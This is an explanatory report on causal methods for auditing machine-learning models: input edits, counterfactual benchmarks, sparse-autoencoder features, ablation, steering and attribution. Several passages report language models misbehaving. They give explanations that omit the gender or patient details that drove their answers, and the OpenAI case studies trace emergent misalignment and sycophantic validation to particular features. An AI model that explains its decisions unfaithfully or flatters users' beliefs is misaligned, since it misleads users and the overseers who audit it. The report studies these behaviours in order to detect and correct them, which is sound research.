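A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a list of numbers called a latent vector, and a decoder, which turns a latent vector back into an image. In the conditional version, both parts also receive the image's class and a label for the concept, so the latent vector only has to describe everything else.

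The researchers used the VAE to generate pairs of images by decoding random latent vectors twice, once with the concept and once without. They also encoded real images, decoded them with the concept label flipped, and compared the classifier's outputs for the original and edited images. Editing real images lets an auditor study particular cases, such as a classifier's mistakes. For example, one classifier was trained on photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. Its predicted probability that a person with glasses was a woman fell from 0.88 to 0.40 after the VAE removed the glasses.

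The table compares both kinds of estimate with the true effect, which the researchers knew because they made the images themselves. The correlational score is the difference in average output between images with and without the concept.

| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited real images | Correlational score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
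| Colour of a bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Colour of a bar | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Object pasted into a room | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Object pasted into a room | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Object pasted into a room | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Generated pairs came within about 0.05 of the true effect each time. Edits of real images often underestimated it, perhaps because the latent vector still contained some information about the concept, so flipping the label only partly changed the picture.

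These tests were easy in that the concept was correlated only with the class, which the VAE received as an input and could therefore hold fixed. In ordinary photographs, a concept is correlated with many unlabelled things. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a VAE may learn these correlations too and, for instance, add cars when used to add bicycles. They expect their method to reduce confounding but probably not remove it.

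The linear model from earlier shows how much this matters. Suppose that whenever the editor raises B by one unit, it also raises A by $\delta$. The measured effect of B is then

$$w_B + \delta\,w_A.$$

With $w_A = 1$ and $w_B = -0.3$, the measured effect is −0.2 when $\delta$ is 0.1, and it has the wrong sign when $\delta$ exceeds 0.3. An editor that had fully learned the correlation between A and B would have $\delta = r$, and the edit would produce the same result as a correlational audit. But an auditor can look at the edited images and see what else has changed, which is much harder to do with a concept vector.

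Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the editor. The auditor can treat the class itself as the concept, which should give a large effect, and can add a meaningless label to a random half of the images, which should give none. On pictures of coloured digits, the class had an effect of 0.152 out of a possible 0.2, and the meaningless label had an effect of 0.003. These results provide little evidence about confounding, since a random label isn't correlated with anything the editor could change by mistake. A harder check would use a concept that is strongly correlated with others but that the classifier is known to ignore.

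Photographs of celebrities were a more realistic test, but the true effect was unknown. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde, the effect of blonde hair on the prediction "woman" was estimated at 0.51 with edited real images and 0.59 with generated pairs, while the correlational score was 0.75. The standard of comparison was another generator, StarGAN, which gave 0.52. This agreement is encouraging, but two generators would also agree if both had learned to add make-up along with blonde hair.

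### Testing hypotheses about skin lesions

Janizek and colleagues used edits to test hypotheses from Visual Concept Ranking (VCR), their gradient-based method. They wanted to explain a result that Xu and colleagues reported in 2025. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o identified malignant skin lesions about equally well on lighter and darker skin. Adding examples improved its performance on darker skin and worsened it on lighter skin.

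VCR needs gradients, which OpenAI doesn't provide, so the researchers used OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, an open model with the same problem. They ran VCR separately for lighter and darker skin, with and without examples in the prompt. In every case except lighter skin with examples, the concepts that most increased the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo", "Purpura/Petechiae" or both. These two concepts responded to surgical ink.

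This implied that adding ink should raise the probability of "malignant" in those three cases but not in the fourth. The researchers drew purple dots at random places on pictures of skin from Gemini 3, and the dots had exactly these effects. The lack of an effect in the fourth case, lighter skin with examples, is especially useful because a model that reacted to any strange mark would probably have reacted there too.

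The generated pictures contained no lesions, so the model might have treated a dark dot as a lesion rather than as ink beside one. Dots of another colour would have helped to separate these explanations, much as DeGrave and colleagues' swaps of random patches did for X-rays. Drawing ink next to real lesions would also show whether the effect is large enough to change a diagnosis. Editing a feature removes its confounding with other features, but the measured effect can still depend on which pictures are edited.

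It is also unclear why the examples mattered. Janizek and colleagues suggest that ink may have been distributed differently between the example images of lighter and darker skin. Each prompt with examples included only 4 malignant and 12 benign images, so one or two inked lesions could make a difference. Researchers could test this by adding ink to the examples themselves, for instance to all the benign ones.

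Two further hypotheses concerned the part of the body in the picture. For OpenFlamingo-4B with examples in the prompt, the concepts that most lowered the probability of "malignant" included "collar", "neck" and "teeth", which responded to images of faces and necks, and "hair", which responded to scalps. The researchers generated pictures of plain skin, faces and scalps, all with lighter skin, and compared the model's outputs. The probability of "malignant" was significantly lower for both faces and scalps than for plain skin, consistent with the VCR results.

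Janizek and colleagues describe this as a lower score for identical lesions on a different background, and warn that the bias could lead to missed diagnoses. But these pictures had no lesions either. The model was right to give a healthy scalp a low probability of cancer, and it might still recognise a melanoma on one. The comparison was also less controlled than the one with dots. A picture of a face differs from a close-up of skin in lighting, distance and much else, so the result is better evidence for an effect of the whole scene than of the face alone.

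### Edited text

Text is easier to edit than photographs because a person can rewrite a sentence. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used edited text to build *CEBaB*, a benchmark for explanation methods. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to change what a review conveyed about the food, service, noise or ambiance while keeping everything else the same. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Other workers judged that 99% of the edits had achieved their goal.

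For any model that predicts a review's star rating, the effect of an edit is the difference between the model's outputs on the original and edited reviews. The benchmark measures how closely an explanation method estimates this effect without seeing the edited review. Most methods did no better than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the combination of opinions the edit is meant to produce and uses the model's output on that review.

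TCAV did no better than random at predicting the direction of the change. For a BERT model that predicted one to five stars, its average error was 1.00 on a scale where random guesses score 1.00 and perfect ones score 0. The baseline scored 0.61. TCAV is at a disadvantage in this comparison because its input doesn't include whether the food is getting better or worse, so it gives the same answer in both cases and can hardly predict the direction.

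Human editors are also inconsistent. For 176 edits, two people were given the same review and goal, and readers usually gave their versions star ratings within one star of each other. This agreement is close enough for measuring large effects, but the remaining differences could hide small ones.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

More recent work uses language models to do the editing. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses these edits to check whether models explain their answers truthfully. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and chose the woman 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

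GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question and rewrote the question with one concept removed or changed. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version and measured how far the distribution of answers moved. They then calculated the correlation between this shift and how often the model's explanations mentioned each concept. A correlation of 1 means the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their influence.

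| Model | Questions about social bias | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

These scores don't establish a ranking of the models, because cost limited the researchers to 30 questions per dataset and the 90% intervals overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on social bias, and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). Individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state affected Claude's answer more than any other concept did, but Claude didn't mention it in any of its explanations.

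Matton and colleagues note that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. If two sentences in a case history point to the same diagnosis, deleting either one alone may not change the answer, even though deleting both would. Correlated features can have low permutation importance for the same reason, and the remedy in both cases is to edit the correlated concepts or features together.

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) uses a simpler test for clinical questions. It deletes the text for a concept, without using another model to write a natural replacement, and checks whether the answer changes. This test takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it misses any effect that shifts the model's confidence without changing its answer.

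In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) question whether a language model's edits are accurate. They wrote causal models for interviews with nurses, descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. In the personal statements, for instance, gender affects education and work experience. GPT-4o turned each set of concept values into a text, following a fixed template and a description of the author. To produce the altered version, they changed one concept, updated the concepts that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again from the same template and description.

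They then tested how well different methods predicted the resulting change in the output of five models, including GPT-4o. "Order" is how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes.

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Order (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Find similar texts, using a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Find texts with similar concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Ask Gemini 1.5 Pro to edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |

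Gemini's edits ordered the effects about as well as guessing would. This was surprising because, on CEBaB, edits by language models had done better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that edits did well there because people had written the correct answers, and people and language models edit short texts in similar ways.

The benchmark also measures a different effect from the interventional one in this report. When gender changes in the benchmark, so do the education and experience that depend on it, as in Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values. An edit that changed only an applicant's gender could therefore give the exact interventional effect and still score worse. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because in a smaller comparison on the personal statements, telling Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed gave an error of 0.54, slightly lower than the 0.57 when it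 could change the concepts that depend on gender.

Matching also had the advantage of searching texts from the same causal model as the test texts. An auditor with data from a different hospital or employer would not have this advantage, and the benchmark doesn't test how well matching works under such a shift.

### Are single edits too artificial?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that changing one concept at a time misses interactions between concepts and can produce impossible cases. When they applied Matton and colleagues' method to records of breast cancer patients, some of the edited records were medically inconsistent.

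Instead, they used pairs of real records that differ in at most two features, and turned each record into a short description. A model answered a question about the first person and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for the second person, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

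If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% of the time with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. Across 7,000 pairs and 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide. But between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it would not take active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve.

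Comparing pairs of real patients avoids impossible patients, but it can't replace editing one feature at a time. If two patients differ in both age and blood pressure and the model's output changes, the auditor can't tell which feature was responsible. The data may also lack rare combinations of features, which an auditor worried about a shift often needs to test. The auditor could use real pairs to find cases where the output changes, then edit one feature at a time to find out why.

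### Edits compared with gradients

Edits and gradients have different practical limits.

| | Gradient along a concept vector | Edited input |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's weights and activations | Only its outputs |
| Cost of another concept | Almost nothing | New edits and new runs of the model |
| Concepts in one audit | Tens of thousands | Usually a few |
| Size of the change | Very small | Anything up to what the model will meet in use |
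| Main risk | The vector includes other concepts | The edit changes other concepts or looks unnatural |

VCR audited 20,000 concepts on 328 skin images. Doing the same with edits would take 6.56 million edited images, and someone would have to check that the edits had worked. CEBaB needed 12,790 edits for just four concepts, which cost about $3,200 before labelling. Gradients are therefore much better for finding unexpected features, and edits for checking the few that seem important.

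Edits can also reveal effects that gradients miss, such as the response to a full-brightness marker in the earlier example. This advantage depends on the edit being realistic, which is easier to achieve when only one word or one small region has to change.

Editing the input is often the only way to measure a feature's causal effect on a model available only through an API. Some APIs return answers without probabilities, so the auditor has to estimate them by asking the same question many times. With 50 answers to each version of a question, the standard error of the difference between two proportions near one half is about 10 percentage points, so the auditor could easily miss an effect smaller than 20 points on a single question. Matton and colleagues reduced this problem by pooling information from similar concepts across questions.

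Janizek and colleagues ran their edits only on OpenFlamingo models, although GPT-4o's behaviour had prompted the study. The same behaviour may have a different cause in GPT-4o. But adding purple dots to an image doesn't require access to the model's gradients, so an auditor could add them to photographs of real lesions and send GPT-4o both the original and edited versions.

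## How are the effects of a language model's internal features measured?

Researchers can measure a feature's effect by editing the input if they can see the feature and change it, as with ink on skin or a sentence about a patient's age. But a language model's answer may also depend on something that isn't in any particular word, such as how hostile a conversation has become. To measure the effect of such a feature, researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that represents it, then change the activations along that direction.

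VCR and TCAV find directions for concepts that an auditor has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without any names. It is a small network that learns to rebuild one layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, it splits an activation vector $x$ into

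$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is how active that direction is on this input, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the SAE's reconstruction error. Training penalises this error and the total activity, so most $f_i$ are zero on any one input. Researchers call the directions "SAE features" or "latents". For Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Marks and colleagues used 64 features per layer dimension.

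SAE features are popular because people can often tell what they respond to. When Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable various features were, from 0 to 100, randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen SAE features averaged 52.8. (The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, who may be better at this than most people.)

A feature can look interpretable even when the model has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found "activity" in a dead fish. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network to see how much of the result remains.

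### Labels from top-activating text

Researchers usually name an SAE feature by collecting the passages that activate it most and asking a person or a language model what they have in common. The label therefore reflects a correlation. If the most formal passages in the dataset are about hospitals, a feature that responds to formality could be labeled "hospitals". Even a correct label describes only what activates the feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the output.

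*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two features in Gemma-2, an open model from Google. One, in an early layer, is most active on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately has no useful effect on what the model writes, and turning it up a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, in a later layer, is most active on words that are not about hair, but turning it up makes the model write about hair.

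Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 words that the feature's direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating words that are among these 20. The output score is how much more likely the 20 words become when the researchers turn the feature up on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"). Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third tended to have the reverse. Few features scored high on both. Labels based on the text that activates a feature are therefore least reliable in the late layers, where features act most directly on the output.

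Choosing features by their output scores also improved steering. On the AxBench benchmark, earlier researchers had scored SAE steering at 0.19 and 0.14 for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised this to 0.55 and 0.47. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but filtering cannot explain all of it, because their own runs scored 0.29 and 0.39 before filtering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features with the highest correlational scores are not the best for steering.

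### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a feature, and steering adds more of it. If $m$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, the effect of ablating feature $i$ on input $x$ is

$$m(x \mid do(f_i = 0)) - m(x).$$

This is the same interventional effect as before, but for a feature inside the network. Zero is a natural value to set an SAE feature to, since most SAE features are off most of the time. For a direction that is always somewhat active, researchers often use its average value over many prompts instead.

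Steering replaces $f_i$ with $f_i + s$ for a chosen strength $s$. Rebuilding the activations with the SAE changes the output slightly even when nobody edits a feature, so researchers have to separate this error from the effect of any edit. Marks and colleagues add the error term $\epsilon(x)$ back in. Another option is to compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one.

Ablation and steering can give very different results for the same feature. Ablating an inactive feature has no effect, even if the model would respond strongly were the feature active. An auditor whose prompts never activate a feature can learn about it only by steering, but strong steering can put the network into states that no real input produces.

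Ablation can also miss a feature that is active and important. Suppose the output is the larger of two features' activations, and both are 1. Ablating either one leaves the output at 1, while ablating both lowers it to 0. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes real cases in which removing one pathway has no effect because another compensates. The remedy, as with correlated concepts in a text, is to ablate the features together.

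### Attribution as an approximation to ablation

Ablating features one at a time is slow. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI typically use an SAE with 2 million features, so ablating each one would take 2 million runs of the model per prompt. They estimate the effects from a gradient instead.

Let $a$ be the activation vector at one token, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts, and $d$ a feature's direction, with length 1. The feature's activity is roughly $a \cdot d$. (This ignores the SAE's encoder, as they do for simplicity.) Let $L$ be the loss on some completion, which is low when the model finds that completion likely, and let $g$ be the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a$. Ablating the feature to its average changes its activity by $(\bar a - a)\cdot d$, and each unit of activity changes the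 loss by about $g \cdot d$. The loss therefore changes by about

$$-(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big).$$

A positive value means that removing the feature would make the completion less likely. One forward pass and one backward pass give $a$ and $g$, and computing each feature's value then takes only a little arithmetic.

The formula assumes a constant slope between $a$ and $\bar a$. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that it works poorly on the flat part of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve like the one that turned opacity into a probability of pneumonia in an earlier example. The table applies the approximation to that curve.

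| Opacity before | Opacity after | True change in output | Estimate from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.74 |

The estimate is less than a third of the true effect when the starting point is on the plateau, and too large when it is in the steep middle. Integrated Gradients fixes this by averaging the slope along the path, and ten evenly spaced points are enough to recover 0.90 in the first row. Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with exact effects in a language model. The simple formula gave accurate estimates for most SAE features, but its estimates were too small in some of the earliest parts of the network, where averaging over ten points helped considerably.

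### What could matter and what did

The gradient $g \cdot d$ measures how the output would change if the feature became more active. The attribution combines this gradient with how active the feature was, so the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a sarcasm feature is at its average level on a prompt, and each additional unit would raise the log-probability of an insulting reply by 2. An anger feature is 3 units above its average, and each additional unit would raise the log-probability by 0.5. Sarcasm has the larger gradient, but attribution multiplies the gradient by the feature's difference from its average, which gives 0 for sarcasm and 1.5 for anger. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend gradients for finding features that could steer a model towards a completion, and attributions for estimating which features led to it. For the same reason, they prefer to compute attributions on completions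 that the model wrote.

An attribution is zero for any feature that stays at its average throughout the audit prompts, even if that feature could become active in deployment. The interventional Shapley value of a linear model has the same property.

### OpenAI's search for the features behind bad answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attributions to improve on an earlier OpenAI method for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning that led to bad behaviour. The earlier method ranks SAE features by how much their average activation changes, then tests the top ones by steering. But fine-tuning can change a feature's activation without that feature causing the bad behaviour, and the features that do cause it may rank too low to be tested.

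Their new ranking needs only the misbehaving model. For each prompt, they sampled one completion with the bad behaviour and one without it, and took the difference between a feature's attributions for the two. Since the prompt is the same and the attributions cover only its tokens, the activations are identical in both cases. Writing $g$ and $g'$ for the gradients of the loss on the bad and the good completion, the difference for each token is

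$$-\big((g - g')\cdot d\big)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big).$$

A feature scores high if it is unusually active on the prompt and favours the bad completion over the good one. The effects of features that only help the model write fluent text should largely cancel out.

In the first case study, fine-tuning on inaccurate health information had made a model misbehave far more broadly, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. In the second, a model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of completions in the first study and 148 in the second. In both, they steered with each of the top 100 features from each ranking, turning it down in the misbehaving model and up in a separate, well-behaved model. GPT-5 graded the results.

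In both case studies, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, in both directions, and their average effect was larger. This is good evidence that the attribution ranking gives the better shortlist, but weaker evidence that attribution itself is the reason, because the two rankings also use different data. The attribution ranking compares good and bad completions from a single model, while the other ranking compares two models. A closer test would rank features by how much more active they are while the model writes the bad completions than while it writes the good ones.

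The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies. Turning it up also had the largest effect of any feature tested, increasing misalignment by 53% in one study and undesirable validation by 40% in the other. GPT-5 summarised the texts that most activate the feature as long-form political argument, but it described the model's writing with the feature turned up as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". An auditor looking for the cause of bad health advice might have skipped the feature if they had only the first description.

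### Should the most influential features go?

A feature can have a large effect and still be a bad one to remove. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B to match names and professions with races and genders, and professions with levels of education. They ranked SAE features by attribution and, separately, by how strongly each feature's activation correlated with a demographic label. Then they ablated the top 100 features per layer from each ranking and measured how far the model's answers about professions were from an even split for race and gender, and from American labour statistics for education.

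Ablating features chosen by attribution reduced racial bias more than ablating features chosen by correlation. Ablating the features with the highest attributions for matching names to races reduced racial bias about professions by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. Ablating correlational features from the task on race and professions barely reduced the bias and lowered accuracy on names by 14.5%. Correlation worked better for education bias. Ablating the correlational features reduced this bias by about 31%, while ablating the features with high attributions increased it by 75.5%, because the model's answers converged towards "Bachelor's" regardless of the profession.

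In the education result, the ablated features probably helped the model tell professions apart, and without them it fell back on a common answer. That is a large causal effect, as the attributions had indicated, so the result doesn't show that the attributions were wrong. But Shan and Mueller couldn't determine from the attributions whether they wanted to keep that effect.

### Do attributions predict measured effects?

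The OpenAI study tested only the top features in each ranking. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared scores with measured effects for a whole set of 116 features. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and an SAE with 32,768 features at one of its middle layers. The texts were sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative.

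Researchers trained two classifiers to predict a sentence's label from its SAE features at the last token. One was a logistic regression, and the other was a small neural network that used only the 116 features. They explained both classifiers' predictions with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and the gradient times the feature's distance from its average. To measure the features' effects, they steered GPT-2 with each feature and recorded the change in how strongly the model preferred "wonderful" to "awful" as the next word.

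For the neural network, the three methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. They agreed much less with the effects of steering. ("Size" ignores the sign of the scores and effects, while "direction" includes it.)

| Classifier and method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
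| Neural network, Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Neural network, gradient times distance | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Logistic regression, all three methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Logistic regression, raw weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

Only correlations above 0.25 remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With 116 features, a correlation of 0.28 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.45, so the relationship is probably real but too weak to identify individual features. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace an intervention.

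That advice is sound, but the experiment is a poor measure of how accurate the methods are. The attributions explain the fitted classifier, while the researchers scored the interventions on GPT-2 because they wanted to know which features affect the language model's output. A classifier can rely on a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful". For the logistic regression, all three methods reduce to a feature's weight times its distance from its average, which is exactly the effect of resetting that feature in the classifier. The scores for individual sentences were therefore exact for the classifier, but their correlation with effects on GPT-2 was only 0.256.

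Averaging the scores also causes a problem. The researchers gave each feature one score by averaging its signed scores over 2,000 sentences. Each signed score used the difference between the feature's value and its average over 100 other sentences. Both samples came at random from the same collection, so the expected average difference is zero. Whether a feature's final score is positive or negative therefore depends largely on which sample happened to have the higher average value for that feature. This would explain why the scores failed to predict direction while the raw weights did fairly well. All the methods used the same two samples, so the same chance differences affected them all, which may also account for some of their agreement.

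Scores for single sentences avoid the cancellation. For the logistic regression, a sentence's SHAP scores for its active features had an average correlation of 0.144 with the direction of the ablation effects, which is weak but better than the −0.311 for the averaged scores.

### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed also made pairs of sentences with a known difference, either by deleting the only emotional word or by adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to the end of a neutral sentence. They tested whether features whose activation had changed got higher attributions than randomly chosen ones. SHAP had an AUC of 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions, which is barely better than guessing.

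They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single change is large enough to detect, and they advise against treating a null result as proof that no feature is responsible. The position of the edit could also explain the difference. The scores are for the last token of a sentence, and an added clause puts the emotional word right beside that token, while a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. Inserting words in the middle and deleting them from the end would distinguish between the two explanations.

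Another reason to be cautious about the 0.792 is that the averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, did exactly as well on insertions as each sentence's own scores. So the result may mean only that the features that usually score high are the ones that react to emotional words.

### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

The experiment by Marks and colleagues is the closest of these to a distribution shift. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using a language model's activations on short professional biographies. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They tested the classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

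Their method is called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). The researchers used attributions on the training biographies to list the SAE features that most affected the classifier's accuracy, which gave 67 features for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B. They read the passages that most activated each feature, along with the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46 irrelevant to a person's profession. One irrelevant feature was active on female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words like "husband" and "née". They kept a feature that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They set the irrelevant features to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the final layer on the same confounded biographies.

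The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, where 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on professions among the four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded training | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
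| Same number of random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Balanced training | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Removing the features and retraining did almost as well as training on balanced data, without using any labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Removing random features had no effect, so the result depended on which features were removed. For Gemma, removal alone also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions, and retraining repaired it. Retraining on confounded data did not bring the bias back, because the classifier had little information about gender left to use.

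Correlation could not have separated the labels from gender here, because the two always agree in the training set. People separated them by reading the features, after attributions shortened the list from tens of thousands of features per layer to a few dozen that a person could check.

### How well has this result held up?

The task may be too easy, because gender in English biographies appears mostly in individual words such as "she" and "his". *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* repeats the Pythia experiment but removes only the 10 irrelevant features that come directly after the model's word embeddings. Accuracy without retraining was 85.6%, close to the 88.5% from removing all 55. Deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the training text and fitting a new classifier to an early layer gave 93.7% accuracy, with 89.2% for the worst group. Editing the text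 therefore worked as well as using the SAE. The post criticizes the dataset rather than the method, and calls for tests on concepts that no list of words can capture, such as the difference between a correct answer and a flattering one.

Better SAEs can improve the result. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained SAEs on more specialised data. Without retraining, Pythia's accuracy rose from 88.5% to 90.2% and its worst-group accuracy from 76.0% to 88.5%. But the paper chose which features to remove by their effects on the balanced set, which Marks and colleagues had avoided using for that purpose. An auditor preparing for an unknown hospital or employer has no such balanced data.

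*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B and extended it to Gemma-2-9B. It also tried a version without attributions, in which a Lasso regression predicts the profession from the SAE features and a person inspects the features with the largest coefficients. Another comparison was a sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only a few SAE features.

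| Method | Gemma-2-2B: profession | Gemma-2-2B: worst group | Gemma-2-9B: profession | Gemma-2-9B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded training | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| Features from attribution, retrained | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| Features from Lasso, retrained | 95.1 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 91.5 |
| Sparse probe | 90.5 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 91.0 |

The improvement from removing features held for both models. The Lasso was at least as good as the attributions and about eight times as fast, not counting the time people spent reading features. It also did well in a separate test on 17 small transformers whose internal connections were known. Its reconstructions of those connections averaged 3.16 errors, compared with 2.98 for an attribution method based on Integrated Gradients and 3.61 for a simpler one.

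This result is compatible with the case against correlational scores, because the biographies are an easy test for a correlational method. Such methods usually err by listing features that the model ignores, and removing those features from a classifier does no harm. A Lasso also adjusts each feature for the others, which a plain correlation doesn't. Most importantly, both methods chose their features on the same kind of confounded biographies that the classifier was trained on. The distribution shifted only when the researchers tested the trimmed classifier on balanced data, so the experiment doesn't show how either ranking would change if the auditor's own biographies came from a different distribution. Yin and colleagues could test this by choosing the features on biographies in which most of the nurses are men.

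## Can these measures tell which reliance will fail after a shift?

Marks and colleagues knew that gender would stop predicting profession in their experiment, because they had built the test set. An auditor who finds that a model relies on some feature usually doesn't know whether this will cause errors at a new hospital. Measuring the model's sensitivity to the feature isn't enough to tell, because the errors also depend on how the feature relates to the outcome where people use the model.

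Suppose features A and B each have mean 0 and variance 1 in both the training data and the data from a new hospital, but the correlation between them changes from −0.8 to +0.6. The table shows the correlation between a model's output and the true outcome.

| Model | True outcome | Sensitivity to B | Correlation with outcome, training data | Correlation with outcome, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
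| A − 0.3B | A | −0.3 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| A − 2B | A | −2 | 0.91 | −0.12 |
| A − 2B | A − 2B | −2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | A − 2B | 0 | 0.91 | −0.12 |

With a weight of −0.3, the model uses B but loses very little performance at the new hospital, while with a weight of −2 its output there is useless. The model in the third row also has a weight of −2 but loses no performance, because the outcome depends on B in the same way at both hospitals. The model in the last row ignores B and does as badly as the second model, because using B would have improved its predictions.

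A weight of −2 isn't far-fetched. If the model can only read A with an error of variance 0.9, the best linear predictor of A in the training data gives B twice as much weight as A, with a minus sign, because B helps to correct the error. (Including that error would change the second row only a little, to 0.86 and −0.11.)

The watermark networks in *Feature salience* behaved similarly. The AUC of those trained on the confounded images fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on balanced images and to 0.86 on images without watermarks. The same networks produced all three results, so no score for the networks alone could have predicted them all. Networks trained without watermarks also did worse on the confounded images (0.85) than on clean ones (0.90), although they could not have learned the shortcut.

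### Features that help without predicting the outcome

Checking which features are unrelated to the outcome doesn't identify those that are unsafe to rely on after a shift, because suppressor variables improve a model's predictions without correlating with the outcome.

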